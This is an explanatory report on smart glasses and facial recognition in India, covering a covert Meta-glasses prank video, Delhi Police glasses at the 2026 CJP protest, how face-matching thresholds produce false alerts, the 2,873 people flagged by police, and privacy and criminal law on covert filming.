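Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Rebelo that Meta has "full responsibility because it built both the camera and the platform". Asked about the case, Meta's spokesperson pointed to the recording light and the terms of service, which require users to obey the law and use the glasses in a "safe, respectful manner". The spokesperson added that people should not use any recording device to harass others or infringe their privacy.

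Meta is right that Parley made the most important choices. He decided to film Shubnam in secret, edited the footage and posted it. The terms allow Meta to act against a wearer like him, although there is no report that it did. But the terms are an agreement between Meta and its customers, and Shubnam was not a party to it. A clause making Parley responsible does not by itself free Meta from any duty it may owe to the people he films.

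The statement also concerns only the glasses. It does not explain why Instagram rejected the first reports or recommended the clip to so many people, neither of which Parley controlled.

Gupta's argument is stronger on this point, because Meta could have reduced the harm through both the design of the glasses and its decisions on Instagram. Reeves notes that creators of prank videos have little reason to cover the recording light, since the people they film don't look closely at their glasses. These creators want an audience, and Instagram provides one. Meta has also recognised the risk by barring developers who build apps for the glasses from encouraging covert filming or harassing pranks.

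Because the glasses and Instagram are both Meta products, Meta had more opportunities to prevent the harm than any other company, but this does not establish that it is legally liable. Assigning it "full responsibility" goes too far, because the clip had more views on YouTube than on Instagram, and Meta controls neither YouTube nor X. Parley could also have posted footage from his friends' phone.

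The Internet Freedom Foundation is trying to make that legal case over the Khan Market video. In a notice to Meta and the creator, it demands Rs 2.05 crore (20.5 million rupees) in damages, ThePrint reported. It argues that Meta owed the man a duty of care "independently of its role as an intermediary", because Meta designed and marketed glasses that look like ordinary spectacles. Safe harbour protects a company that carries other people's posts, so a claim about the design of a camera might get around it. No Indian court appears to have ruled on that argument yet.

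## Which police and college officials wore smart glasses at protests?

Delhi Police officers almost certainly wore smart glasses at the CJP protest in July 2026. The kind they wore is less clear, and no published footage or document shows that any particular pair recorded a protester. The claim about college officials is weaker because it comes from one anonymous student.

### Lady Shri Ram College, April 2026

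On 13 April, students at Lady Shri Ram College, a women's college in Delhi, noticed their principal, Kanika Ahuja, in a video about a bill to reserve seats for women. The video was on the Instagram page of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The students objected that the college had often restricted student politics by calling itself "apolitical", though they said they did not oppose the bill. They protested on campus two days later.

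ThePrint's *Meta glasses, locked gates* (2026) quoted a second-year student as saying that members of the administration had been wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses to record the protesters. The student also said parents, including the student's own, had received calls telling them to stop their children from protesting if they wanted to avoid disciplinary action.

The article doesn't name an administrator, describe any footage from the glasses, or include a reply from the college about them. Ahuja's remarks in the article are about the BJP video and the protest itself. The student body's written statement gives the claim a little support because it demanded that the college delete images of protesters taken without consent, though someone could have taken those images with a phone. Students also said that the college put up CCTV cameras within two hours of the protest starting, after earlier refusing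 cameras at the gates for lack of money.

The phone calls don't corroborate the claim about the glasses. College staff know many students by sight and have their parents' numbers, so they could have made the calls without recording anyone.

### The CJP protest

Abhijeet Dipke launched the satirical Cockroach Janta Party online in May 2026, after India's chief justice, Surya Kant, made a remark about "parasites" and "cockroaches". It gained millions of followers within days, according to NDTV's *Delhi Cop Who Slapped Woman During CJP Protest Removed From Jantar Mantar*. In June, Dipke returned from the United States to lead protests over NEET, the national entrance test for medical colleges. The protesters alleged that exam papers had leaked and grading was irregular. They wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign and the government to overhaul the agency that runs the test.

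The sit-in at Jantar Mantar began around 20 June with police permission, according to *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026). A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to stop police from using facial recognition at peaceful protests. *Smile, You're At A Protest*, a newsletter from Decode, the technology desk of the Indian outlet BOOM, puts the sit-in at 36 days, which would make 25 July its last day. The activist Sonam Wangchuk began a hunger strike there on 28 June, and the protest gained momentum after police forcibly took him to hospital on 18 July.

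On 20 July thousands of people gathered to march to Parliament, although police had refused permission, and police used tear gas and batons against them. For *India*, its report on the crackdown, Human Rights Watch verified six videos of security officers using batons or tear gas on protesters or throwing stones at them, and one of protesters beating a police officer. Police accused the protesters of large-scale violence, which the party denied.

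### Sandeep Lamba's glasses

Videos from the march on 20 July appear to show Sandeep Lamba, an Additional Deputy Commissioner of Police, slapping a woman protester. Hindustan Times' *Senior cop who ‘slapped’ protesting woman removed from security duty* (2026) reports that police then took him off all security duties in New Delhi and sent him back to his usual post in the North East district. On 28 July the Delhi High Court refused to remove him as supervisor of a police inquiry. According to NDTV, the judge said Lamba should face consequences for any wrongdoing, but that the court should not assume guilt before a fair trial.

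The glasses drew far less attention than the slap. Rebelo wrote that Lamba had been seen wearing smart glasses at the protest site on 20 July, but did not say by whom. In *Protest Surveillance*, an opinion piece for The Quint, Pahwa credited Decode with spotting the glasses and said that they had a camera but that it was unclear what else they could do. The two reports may therefore rest on a single identification. It probably came from photographs, because BOOM reported that people had photographed officers in consumer smart glasses, though its newsletter did not name Lamba.

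None of these three accounts shows that Lamba was recording. They don't mention a lit recording light, a clip from the glasses, or whether he was wearing them when he slapped the woman. Many consumer camera glasses also work as sunglasses and headphones, so an officer could wear a pair all day without filming anyone.

Pahwa had little doubt that police were recording videos to run facial recognition on the protesters. That is a reasonable view of the police operation as a whole, since police had vans and fixed cameras for the purpose, but it doesn't establish what Lamba's glasses were being used for.

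### Meta or AjnaLens?

Two outlets reported that police wore Meta glasses but did not name the officers, who may have included Lamba. Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?* referred to visuals of police wearing them on duty. The News Minute's *Explained* referred to similar visuals and said police were also filming with phones and camcorders. Neither outlet said how many officers wore the glasses or how it knew they were made by Meta.

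These reports are probably not independent, because much of their wording is very similar. The *Statement on Mass Surveillance During Protests* from SFLC.in, a digital rights group, also mentions smart glasses, but it lists the police's reported tools in exactly the same order as Brut does. It is safer to treat all three as one report.

The name "Meta" may also be a mistake. In January 2026 Delhi Police announced that officers would wear smart glasses with facial recognition at the Republic Day parade. *Delhi Police To Use AI-Powered Smart Glasses For Republic Day 2026 Surveillance* (Rahul M, 2026) described the glasses as Indian-made, but The Sunday Guardian called them "Meta smart glasses" with built-in facial recognition, which Meta's glasses do not have. A reporter who saw an officer in AjnaLens glasses six months later could easily have made the same mistake.

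BOOM's newsletter is more useful here because it distinguishes between the two kinds of glasses, so its writer is less likely to have confused them. It reported that officers at the sit-in wore face-matching glasses from AjnaLens, and that people had also photographed officers in consumer glasses. However, the newsletter summarises a longer Decode investigation and does not explain how Decode knew that the officers' glasses were from AjnaLens.

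Rahim makes the same claim about AjnaLens and attaches procurement records to his petition. Such records can show that Delhi Police bought the glasses, but not that an officer wore them at Jantar Mantar in July. The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police’s use of ‘facial recognition’* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, told the Supreme Court in August that "spectacles are used", but this is one side's allegation. The New Indian Express report of face-matching glasses at the protest, which Outlook India's *Meta’s AI Glasses Can See, Hear and Record* relayed, gives some further support.

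Protesters could not easily tell Meta glasses from AjnaLens glasses. A student named Bhoomi said in Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* that she believed some officers wore Meta glasses with facial recognition. The reporter, Rashi Choudhary, could not verify this. Bhoomi may have seen Meta glasses and assumed they could recognise her, or seen AjnaLens glasses and called them by the better-known name.

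Officers at the sit-in probably wore both consumer smart glasses and AjnaLens glasses. The evidence for consumer glasses comes mostly from photographs, and the evidence for AjnaLens mostly from purchase records, the January announcement and press reports. Lamba's glasses could have been either kind.

### What Delhi Police has said

Delhi Police has said much more about facial recognition than about glasses. On 24 July, Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026) reported that police had placed facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points and linked them to their database. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, police later told the Supreme Court that they had used the technology only to find people with criminal records. The detailed summary of the police affidavit in Brut's *How Delhi Police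 Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* does not mention glasses.

During the sit-in, Brut noted that police had not publicly explained how officers were using the glasses. Police do not appear to have said since which models officers wore, whether the force or the officers owned them, or where any footage went. Rahim has asked the Supreme Court to make police disclose their devices, databases and contracts with suppliers.

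Speaking about police recordings in general, a senior officer told The Indian Express that there were no fixed rules on how long to keep them and that police might retain footage they needed for future investigations.

### The other filming at the sit-in

Even without any glasses, police were filming the protesters extensively. Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the students' union at Jawaharlal Nehru University, complained about this to the Delhi High Court on 15 July. Brut and The News Minute summarised her main allegations:

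- Police had watched the protesters continuously since 20 June, using a permanent tower at the site as well as photographers and videographers.
- They filmed people eating, resting and getting medical help.
- They went on photographing and filming women whose clothes were soaked by heavy rain.
- They threatened to send pictures and videos of students to their parents, guardians and colleges.

Rahim made similar allegations two weeks later. He added that officers pushed cameras into people's faces and that some, including plainclothes officers, filmed on their personal phones. He says in his petition that it draws on press reports, so it does not independently confirm Ghosh's allegations.

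There is little dispute that police filmed the protest. On the evening of 20 July, Choudhary saw a man standing with police officers and filming the crowd with a large video camera. She later saw another man, in civilian clothes and a vest marked "Delhi Police", filming throughout the speeches. Thapliyal (2026) reported in *'Only Ensuring Law & Order'* that police opposed Ghosh's petition in court that same day. Their lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, argued that police routinely film protests to maintain order and that protesters post plenty of videos of themselves. He denied any "snooping" and called the petition "luxury litigation".

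Mehta's argument is a fair reply to people who object to any police cameras at a protest, but it doesn't justify the alleged threats, because keeping order does not require sending a student's picture to their parents. Saying that filming is routine is also too general an answer to the allegation that women were filmed in wet clothes. No court had tested either allegation when Ghosh and Rahim filed their petitions, and the public evidence for both is mainly protesters' accounts.

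BOOM went further than the petitions, reporting that officers had also threatened to send photographs to future employers, and that women soaked by the rain said officers had filmed them at close range with smart glasses and handheld cameras. The women's account is the most direct allegation that police used smart glasses to record protesters, rather than only wearing them.

The newsletter does not name the women or explain how they knew the glasses were recording. A woman can see an officer in smart glasses staring at her from a metre away, but she may not be able to tell whether the camera is on, as with Parley's pair in March. Rahim's account of a similar incident does not specify which cameras the officers used.

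### Why it matters who owned the glasses

Rahim objects to officers filming on their personal phones because the footage is outside any official system, with no record that it exists and no rule on how long to keep it. His objection applies equally to an officer's own smart glasses, because their recordings would also end up on the officer's phone. The officer could then send a student's picture to the student's parents, and the force might never find out.

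Police-issued glasses are more powerful if they can match faces, since they may give the officer a protester's name on the spot. They are also easier to trace, because the force has purchase records and can find out who had them on a given day if it keeps track. Police took a step in this direction in October, when they issued body cameras to frontline officers in the New Delhi area. The footage could serve as evidence in examining allegations of police excesses, according to The New Indian Express' *Bodycams for Delhi cops on protest duty amid allegations of excesses* (2026). This helps protesters only if officers cannot choose which recordings are kept.

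Even if the force owns the glasses, police could keep the footage indefinitely without clear retention rules. It is also unclear who owns the phones used with the AjnaLens glasses. Rahul M described the face databases as being on police mobiles, while BOOM placed them on "the officer's own phone". BOOM may have meant only the phone the officer carries. If it meant a personal phone, even police-issued glasses would leave police data on a device the force does not fully control.

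Ownership also affects whether an officer is acting for the police or for himself. Rebelo described Lamba's glasses as a camera in the hands of the state. That would clearly be true if the police had issued them, but Lamba may have bought his own, in which case any recording could have been police evidence or a private video. The protesters could not have known which, and they could not have treated him as a passer-by with a camera, because he was a senior officer at a protest that police were controlling by force.

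Whether footage came from police equipment or an officer's own glasses could matter in the cases over the violence on 20 July. Two days after the march, the Delhi High Court ordered the authorities to preserve all relevant records of the police action, including CCTV footage and "any videography", NDTV reported. Police can easily find recordings from their own vans and fixed cameras. If an officer had filmed the march with his own glasses, the police would have to learn that the clip existed, and would then probably depend on him to hand it over.

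## How do police glasses match faces, and how often might they be wrong?

The face-matching glasses that Delhi Police announced for the Republic Day parade on 26 January 2026 came from AjnaLens, a brand of the Mumbai firm Dimension NXG. Devesh Kumar Mahla, Additional Commissioner of Police for New Delhi, said that officers, including sub-inspectors, would wear them and that the force had bought enough pairs, but he did not disclose the number or cost, according to Firstpost's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026).

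Officers wore smart glasses again in February, at an international AI summit in Delhi. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) described the glasses as part of a network with more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras and 32 control rooms. It did not name the make, but AjnaLens is the most likely. Police were probably using the AjnaLens glasses at the CJP protest by July. There appears to be no public count of the people the glasses flagged at any of these events.

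### From a face to a coloured box

AjnaLens glasses seem to work like most facial recognition, except that the camera sits on an officer's face and the list sits in the officer's pocket:

1. The camera films the crowd, and software finds the parts of the picture that contain faces.
2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called a template. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.
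3. Software on the officer's phone compares the template with those of the people in the police records and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score passes the match threshold, a red box appears around the face. Otherwise the box is green.

A common way to score the similarity of two templates is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, and close to 0 if the templates have little in common. A manufacturer can convert this score to a percentage.

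BOOM reported that the matching needs no network connection, because the phone holds an encrypted copy of the records. This is useful in a crowd large enough to overload the mobile network. But the list is only as current as the phone's last update, so a person could still trigger an alert after police had corrected their record elsewhere.

A green box means that no photograph on the phone scored above the threshold. This can also happen when the camera gets a poor view of a wanted man or when an offender is not on the list, although Mahla said a green box "clearly indicates that the person has no criminal involvement". A red box means that a face looks sufficiently like a photograph in the records, though Mahla described it as meaning that the person has a criminal record.

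### Masks, old photographs and hidden weapons

Mahla also said that the glasses could match someone to a photograph taken 20 years earlier, and that changing one's appearance would not prevent a match. Security Today's *How AI smart glasses with colour-coded alerts strengthened Delhi Police security* said that the software could recognise people despite masks, caps and beards, and Rahul M added make-up.

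These claims are plausible up to a point. Developers can train software on masked faces, and BOOM reported that police used such algorithms on CJP protesters who had covered their faces. But a mask hides much of what distinguishes one person from another, leaving the software to compare the eyes and forehead. Police can lower the match threshold to keep finding masked people, but they will get more false matches. If they leave it unchanged, they will miss more of the people they want. Ageing creates the same problem, particularly if the old photograph shows a teenager. Mahla was speaking a few days before a major parade, when he had good reason to discourage anyone planning trouble. Neither he nor AjnaLens appears to have published supporting test results.

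The glasses also have a thermal camera, which Mahla said would help officers notice concealed weapons and metal objects. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, so it cannot see through cloth or identify metal. A knife under a shirt shows up only if it makes the cloth over it warmer or cooler than the cloth around it, and the difference fades as the knife warms up against the body. A phone or water bottle can have a similar effect. In the police descriptions, thermal imaging has no role in matching faces.

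### Who is on the phone?

Reports differ widely on how many people the glasses search for. Security Today reported about 65,000 after the January parade, while BOOM reported "over 10,000 profiles" when covering the July protest. Police may have loaded a shorter list for the protest, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Neither figure fits Mahla's statement that the phones would carry "the full database of criminals". The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* put the central facial recognition database at around 350,000 people. Official figures for that database have varied. According to The News Minute, in 2025 a senior officer spoke of just over 20,000 known criminals, while reports around Independence Day that year gave about 300,000.

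The January list covered criminals, "proclaimed offenders" (people a court has declared to be evading it) and suspects, so it included people no court had convicted. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) cites police sources who said the fixed cameras at the CJP protest searched for wanted criminals, absconders, "history-sheeters" (people on whom the police keep a running file as habitual offenders) and "Bad Characters". The sources also said the cameras did not use Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

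It is less clear whether police also search for people because they protest. According to The News Minute, The Indian Express found in 2019 that Delhi Police was running facial recognition on three sets of records, including one of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" drawn from protest footage. Global Voices wrote that the cameras at the February summit searched for repeat protesters, among others. Police have since told the Supreme Court that their records cover only people accused of serious offences. No public document shows whether the set from protest footage still exists or if any of it is on officers' phones.

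The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India’s Gen Z Protests* (2026) argued that the databases probably over-represent Dalits, Adivasis, Muslims and communities that colonial law once branded as criminal. Outsiders cannot check this because police do not publish the lists. If it is true, members of these communities will tend to resemble more of the faces on the lists, so they face a higher risk of a false alert even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The software is often less accurate for some groups than others. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* pointed to tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which false match rates were higher for some demographic groups.

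### What a threshold of 80% means

BOOM put the glasses' match threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. The 80% figure may come from an older system. According to Rahim, Delhi Police said in 2022, in reply to a right-to-information request, that it treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. The force announced the glasses more than three years later. Civilsdaily, a site that coaches candidates for civil service exams, called the 80% an "accuracy rate".

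The manufacturer chooses the scale for the match score, so a score of 80% does not mean that there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person, or that four out of five alerts are right. Two strangers might typically score 20% with one program and 60% with another, and both programs could be equally good at telling people apart.

Testers can measure how reliable a score is by running the software on many pairs of photographs of people whose identities are known and counting two kinds of error. A false match occurs when two strangers score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. BOOM found no published error rates or independent audits for the police glasses. Its newsletter called 60% to 80% "a generous definition of certainty" in a dense crowd, which may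 be right, but the percentages alone aren't enough to establish that.

To judge how far to trust a red box, an officer would need to know the false match rate, the length of the list, the size of the crowd and how many listed people are in it.

### An invented example

No error rates for the glasses are public, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose officers scan each of 20,000 unlisted people once, and every comparison between a face and a listed photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Suppose the glasses also correctly find 90 listed people in the crowd.

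The phone compares each face with the whole list, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a false match per comparison can produce many false alerts. If *f* is that chance and *L* is the number of people on the list, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*L*, assuming the comparisons are independent. With 10,000 people on the list, this chance is just under 1%, or about 200 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000. With 65,000 people on the list, it is about 6.3%, or about 1,260 false alerts in the same crowd.

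The 90 correct alerts are therefore about 31% of all alerts with the shorter list, and only 7% with the longer one. The results change a great deal with the assumed rate:

| Chance of a false match per comparison | False alerts, list of 10,000 | Alerts that are right | False alerts, list of 65,000 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 20 | 82% | 130 | 41% |
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | 31% | 1,260 | 7% |
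| 1 in 100,000 | 1,900 | 5% | 9,560 | 1% |

In its tests of facial recognition software, NIST often adjusts each program's threshold until it produces one false match per million comparisons, then compares how many true matches the programs miss. One in a million is therefore a reasonable rate to assume, but it is not a measurement of AjnaLens. The best programs in NIST's tests can search millions of good photographs with few false alerts, which implies a much lower rate per comparison. But officers at a protest get blurred, tilted and half-covered faces, and they may be using a threshold that nobody has calibrated for such pictures. The real rate for AjnaLens could be in any row of the table, or outside it.

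The example makes the longer list look slightly worse than it is, because a longer list would normally find more of the people police want. It also makes the glasses look better than they are in one respect, because an officer who stands at Jantar Mantar all day will scan many people repeatedly. A protester who looks like someone on the list may get a red box each time they walk past.

### Vans, fixed cameras and the city network

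The glasses were a small part of the facial recognition at the CJP protest. Police parked a van called Ikshana at the site, with eight cameras on a telescopic mast that gave a view in every direction. Computers inside it matched faces live, read number plates and measured crowd density. Pahwa described the van as a leftover from the G20 summit. A second vehicle, DP-Drishti, took in pictures from nearby CCTV cameras and showed match scores on a screen. The Indian company Aditya Infotech built both under its CP PLUS brand, according to BOOM. Four fixed facial recognition units stood at the entry and exit points, and Rahim says police added CCTV cameras on the night of 23 July. About 25,000 cameras across the city feed a command centre at police headquarters. The home minister, Amit Shah, opened the centre in February 2026. At the launch, police said 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working, The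 News Minute reported.

### The 2,873 people

On 27 July, police sources told reporters that facial recognition had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the protest. In August, police repeated the figure in a sworn written statement to the Supreme Court.

Most of the matches seem to have come from fixed cameras and CCTV. On 25 July The Week (2026) reported an earlier count of over 2,500 alongside the news of the four fixed units. NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* described officers going through hundreds of gigabytes of CCTV footage of the clashes. Both accounts may be right, since police added the fixed units after the violence on 20 July and would have needed recordings or the vans to identify people from that day. No published account attributes any of the 2,873 matches to the glasses, but they may have contributed some, because Outlook Business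 relayed a report that police used glasses alongside CCTV and social media videos to identify people.

The affidavit covers 20 to 26 July. Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* gave the same total for a period ending on 25 July. This is probably a mistake, because the system flagged at least one person on 26 July.

Police attributed 2,402 of the matches to Crime Kundli, the force's own biometric database, and 471 to dossier records. They linked 92 of the people to more than ten cases each and classed 47 as history-sheeters, Brut reported. The offences included murder, rape and robbery, but Civilsdaily reported that 1,884 of the 2,873 matches, almost two thirds, were in a residual category of other offences. It added that police did not specify who had been convicted, who was awaiting trial and who had only been named in a case.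 The residual category may include serious crimes, but its size is a reason to doubt, without more detail, that the database holds only serious offenders.

The figure does not show that any of these people broke the law at the protest, as Brut pointed out. To show how well the system works, police would also have to publish how many faces they scanned and how many of the matches were correct. Rahim puts the crowd at over 10,000 at its peak. The number of people flagged would equal more than a quarter of that, although many more people must have attended over the seven days.

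### Flagged at the protest while in prison

Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported on 4 September that a check of police, jail and court records had found that at least 25 of the people flagged were in prison at the time. The Indian Express apparently did the check, since the tags on Sankpal's Marathi report, *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw*, credit it with the investigation.

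Civilsdaily, which gives the fullest account, reports that the check covered 205 people: 101 accused of murder, 61 of rape, 37 of attempted murder and six of sexual offences against children. The 25 were in Delhi's Tihar, Mandoli and Rohini prisons. The system had flagged 21 of them on 25 July.

That is 12% of the people checked, but the error rate for all 2,873 could be higher or lower. The 205 were not a random sample. People accused of murder or rape are more likely to be in custody than people accused of lesser offences, so a check of this group will find more prisoners. On the other hand, the check could find a false match only if the listed person was in prison, so it would have missed any protester wrongly matched to someone who was free that day.

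The 25 impossible matches are better read as a minimum for the number of false matches among the 205. Suppose that listed people were equally likely to be falsely matched whether or not they were in prison, and that half of those accused of such crimes were in prison in July. There would then be about 50 false matches. If only a quarter were in prison, there would be about 100. These proportions are invented too, but they show roughly how far the true number could exceed 25.

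The evidence does not establish Civilsdaily's conclusion that the errors came from a failure of the database and the matching rather than from borderline images. A protester may have closely resembled a prisoner, police may have filed a photograph under the wrong name, or some prison records may contain mistakes. The errors clustered on 25 July, perhaps because of a fault that day or because police processed a lot of footage then. They are also weak evidence about the glasses, which use different cameras and a shorter list.

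### What police say happens after a match

Police said in the affidavit that they do not act on a match alone, and that officers carry out field checks to confirm who the person is and whether they were at the protest. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reported that a special police team would examine only those of the 2,873 with records of serious offences, and that protesters without such records would not be investigated.

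A proper field check would have caught the 25 prisoners, since the state knew where they were. Police had told the court that further verification was still pending, so the prisoners' presence in the total does not prove that the checks fail. It does mean that police presented the 2,873 as people "identified" at the protest when they were still matches awaiting confirmation. On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the cases against the protesters but let police open a new one against the 2,873, whom its order described as having "serious and grave criminal antecedents", according to a later report in The Week (2026). Permission to open a case does not establish that the 2,873 were at the protest.

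Earlier cases give some reason to doubt the assurance. The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, an investigation with the Pulitzer Center, found people whom Delhi Police had arrested solely because of facial recognition, without solid supporting evidence. One man, whom it called Ali, was arrested in March 2020 and spent more than four and a half years in jail before getting bail. His trial had not finished.

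An officer wearing the glasses may have to check a match within seconds. Mahla said in January that an officer could quickly verify a person's details and, if necessary, detain them immediately. The officer can ask for identification, which may clear up a mistake faster than an inquiry weeks later. But comparing the person's face with the photograph on the phone is a weak check, because the software has already picked a photograph that looks like them.

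Police also told the court that the system does not "automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present", in a passage that Roy quoted. Police may well keep no profile of people who match nothing, but the system must still process every face it detects, at least for a moment, because it can rule someone out only by turning their face into a template and comparing it with the list. Police have not said publicly how soon they delete those templates. Even after deleting them, police could run the same faces against a different list later if they kept the video.

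## Is it legal in India to film a protester covertly and post the video?

No Indian law makes it a crime simply to film a clothed adult in a public place, even secretly. Posting the film carries more legal risk, because a post can defame or abuse the person shown, who may also be able to sue for invasion of privacy. Altering the image or mocking the person adds to the risk, depending on what the edit implies and whom it targets. No Indian court appears to have ruled on covert filming with smart glasses, so lawyers must rely on statutes and judgments about other matters.

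### What Puttaswamy decided

In August 2017, nine Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the Constitution protects privacy. They held that this protection comes from Article 21, which covers life and personal liberty, and from the other freedoms the Constitution guarantees. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had brought the case in 2012 to challenge the Aadhaar identity system. The government had cited judgments from 1954 and 1962 to argue that the Constitution did not guarantee a right to privacy. The judges left the legality of Aadhaar to a later bench, and the case did not concern filming.

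The judges wrote six opinions. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for himself and three others, accepted that people can expect less privacy in public than at home. But he concluded that privacy is "not lost or surrendered merely because the individual is in a public place", since it belongs to the person as part of their dignity.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation was drawing on this passage when he told Rebelo the court had held that privacy attaches to the person, not the place. He describes the passage accurately, but only four of the nine judges signed that opinion, and they were not deciding a dispute about a public place. A lower court would take the opinion seriously but would still have to decide how much privacy someone keeps at a protest.

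Chandrachud also set a test for interference with privacy by the state. A law must authorise the interference, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the means must be proportionate to that aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a requirement for safeguards against abuse. When five judges decided the Aadhaar challenge itself in 2018, the majority explained proportionality in more detail, asking whether the measure served its aim, whether a less intrusive one would work equally well, and whether the benefit justified the harm to the right.

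This test does not fit private people well, because they do not need a statute to authorise their filming and have no state aim to prove.

### Can Shubnam use a fundamental right against Parley?

Fundamental rights in India mainly restrain the state. But in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, decided in January 2023, four of five Supreme Court judges held that people can also enforce the rights in Articles 19 and 21 against private persons. Article 19 covers free speech and peaceful assembly, and Article 21 now includes privacy, so on its face the ruling lets Shubnam assert a constitutional right to privacy against Parley.

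The majority did not explain how such a claim would work. A high court can issue orders to "any person", but judges usually expect a private defendant to be performing some public function, and a prankster is not. Justice B.V. Nagarathna disagreed with the majority on this point and thought that someone wronged by a private person should generally bring an ordinary civil case, unless a statute gave them a right.

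In Puttaswamy, Justice S.A. Bobde wrote that privacy is both a fundamental right and a right under common law, the law that judges develop through cases. He said the two rights have the same content but differ in whom they bind and which court enforces them. If he is right, Shubnam could bring an ordinary suit for invasion of privacy without relying on Kaushal Kishor.

Kaushal Kishor could also help Parley. All five judges agreed that the state may restrict speech only on the grounds listed in Article 19(2), which include defamation, decency and public order but not privacy. The majority added that courts cannot create further restrictions by setting another fundamental right against free speech. Parley could argue that his video is speech and that an order to delete it on privacy grounds is such a restriction. Shubnam's lawyers could reply that damages for a recognised civil wrong are different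 from a new limit on speech, but the judgment does not settle this.

An older case, *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), is in some ways more useful to both sides. The Supreme Court said that a person can claim damages from someone who publishes private matters about them without consent, even if everything published is true, but that the position may differ for people who voluntarily enter a controversy. Parley could argue that Shubnam did so by joining a public protest about a disputed bill. But Shubnam had not volunteered for a prank, and the protest does not explain why their appearance should be publicly ridiculed.

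### Is being visible the same as consenting?

Gupta responds that accepting a stranger's glance in public does not mean agreeing to covert filming, hostile questions and a broadcast to millions. In his view, capture, storage and circulation "change the act entirely". He also cites the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on transgender rights, which treats gender identity as part of the dignity that Article 21 protects. He argues that such a video can out a trans person and lead to harassment.

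Shubnam made a similar point to Feminism in India's *Is India Ready To Handle AI Glasses?*. They said that being in public does not give strangers or companies permission to use a person for their own purposes, and that a video gives another person control over someone's social standing.

Ukkalam Rammohan Rao, a former cybercrime police officer quoted in the same article, took the opposing view. He said that recording someone in a public place may be a moral offence but is not a crime, and that legal remedies begin when someone misuses the recording.

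There are good reasons not to restrict filming by law. A rule requiring the consent of everyone in view would make it nearly impossible to film a protest, and would let people who behave badly in public block evidence of it. Under such a rule, the videos that appear to show a senior police officer slapping a protester on 20 July would have required the officer's consent, which nobody would expect the person filming to seek.

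Covert recording is also sometimes useful, and a blanket ban would prevent reporting like that in *R.K. Anand v. Registrar, Delhi High Court* (2009). In that case, a television channel had used hidden cameras to record lawyers trying to influence a witness in a criminal trial. The Supreme Court found that the broadcast served an important public purpose. It refused to require journalists to get a court's permission before showing such material, because that would amount to censorship in advance.

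These arguments give Parley little support. They protect recordings of events that the public has an interest in, whereas he approached a private person and posted their reaction as entertainment. Gupta is more persuasive about the broadcast than about the filming, because most of what he objects to happened after Parley had finished recording. A sensible rule would probably depend on why someone filmed, whether they provoked the scene and what they published, with secrecy as one factor among several. Indian law has no such rule for private people, although a judge could develop one through privacy claims.

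### What the criminal offences require

Most of the possible offences are in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024. The others are in the Information Technology Act and the law on transgender persons. The prison terms below are for a first conviction.

| Offence | What a prosecutor would need to prove | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Voyeurism (section 77 of the code) | Someone watched or photographed a woman in a "private act", such as undressing or using a toilet, where she would expect not to be observed, or shared such an image | 1 to 3 years |
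| Stalking (section 78) | A man followed a woman and repeatedly contacted or tried to contact her despite clear disinterest, or monitored her use of the internet | Up to 3 years |
| Insulting a woman's modesty (section 79) | Someone meant to insult a woman's modesty through words, gestures or an intrusion on her privacy | Up to 3 years |
| Defamation (section 356) | Someone published an allegation about a person, meaning to harm their reputation or having reason to know it would | Up to 2 years |
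| Violation of privacy (section 66E of the Information Technology Act) | Someone captured or published an image of a person's "private area" without consent | Up to 3 years |
| Abuse (section 18(d) of the transgender persons law) | Someone harmed or endangered a transgender person's mental or physical well-being, including by verbal or emotional abuse | 6 months to 2 years |

Neither the voyeurism offence nor section 66E covers Parley's clip. Voyeurism requires a private act, and Shubnam was at a demonstration. Section 66E requires an image of a "private area", which means the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breasts, naked or in underwear, and she was wearing a sari. Outlook India is right that the section is too narrow for general filming, although it does apply in public places and would cover someone who used smart glasses to film up a person's skirt on the metro. Rao named section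 66E as a remedy for harassment and deepfakes, and said that the available provisions protect only women. But the section protects "any person", and it does not cover harassment unless the image shows a private area.

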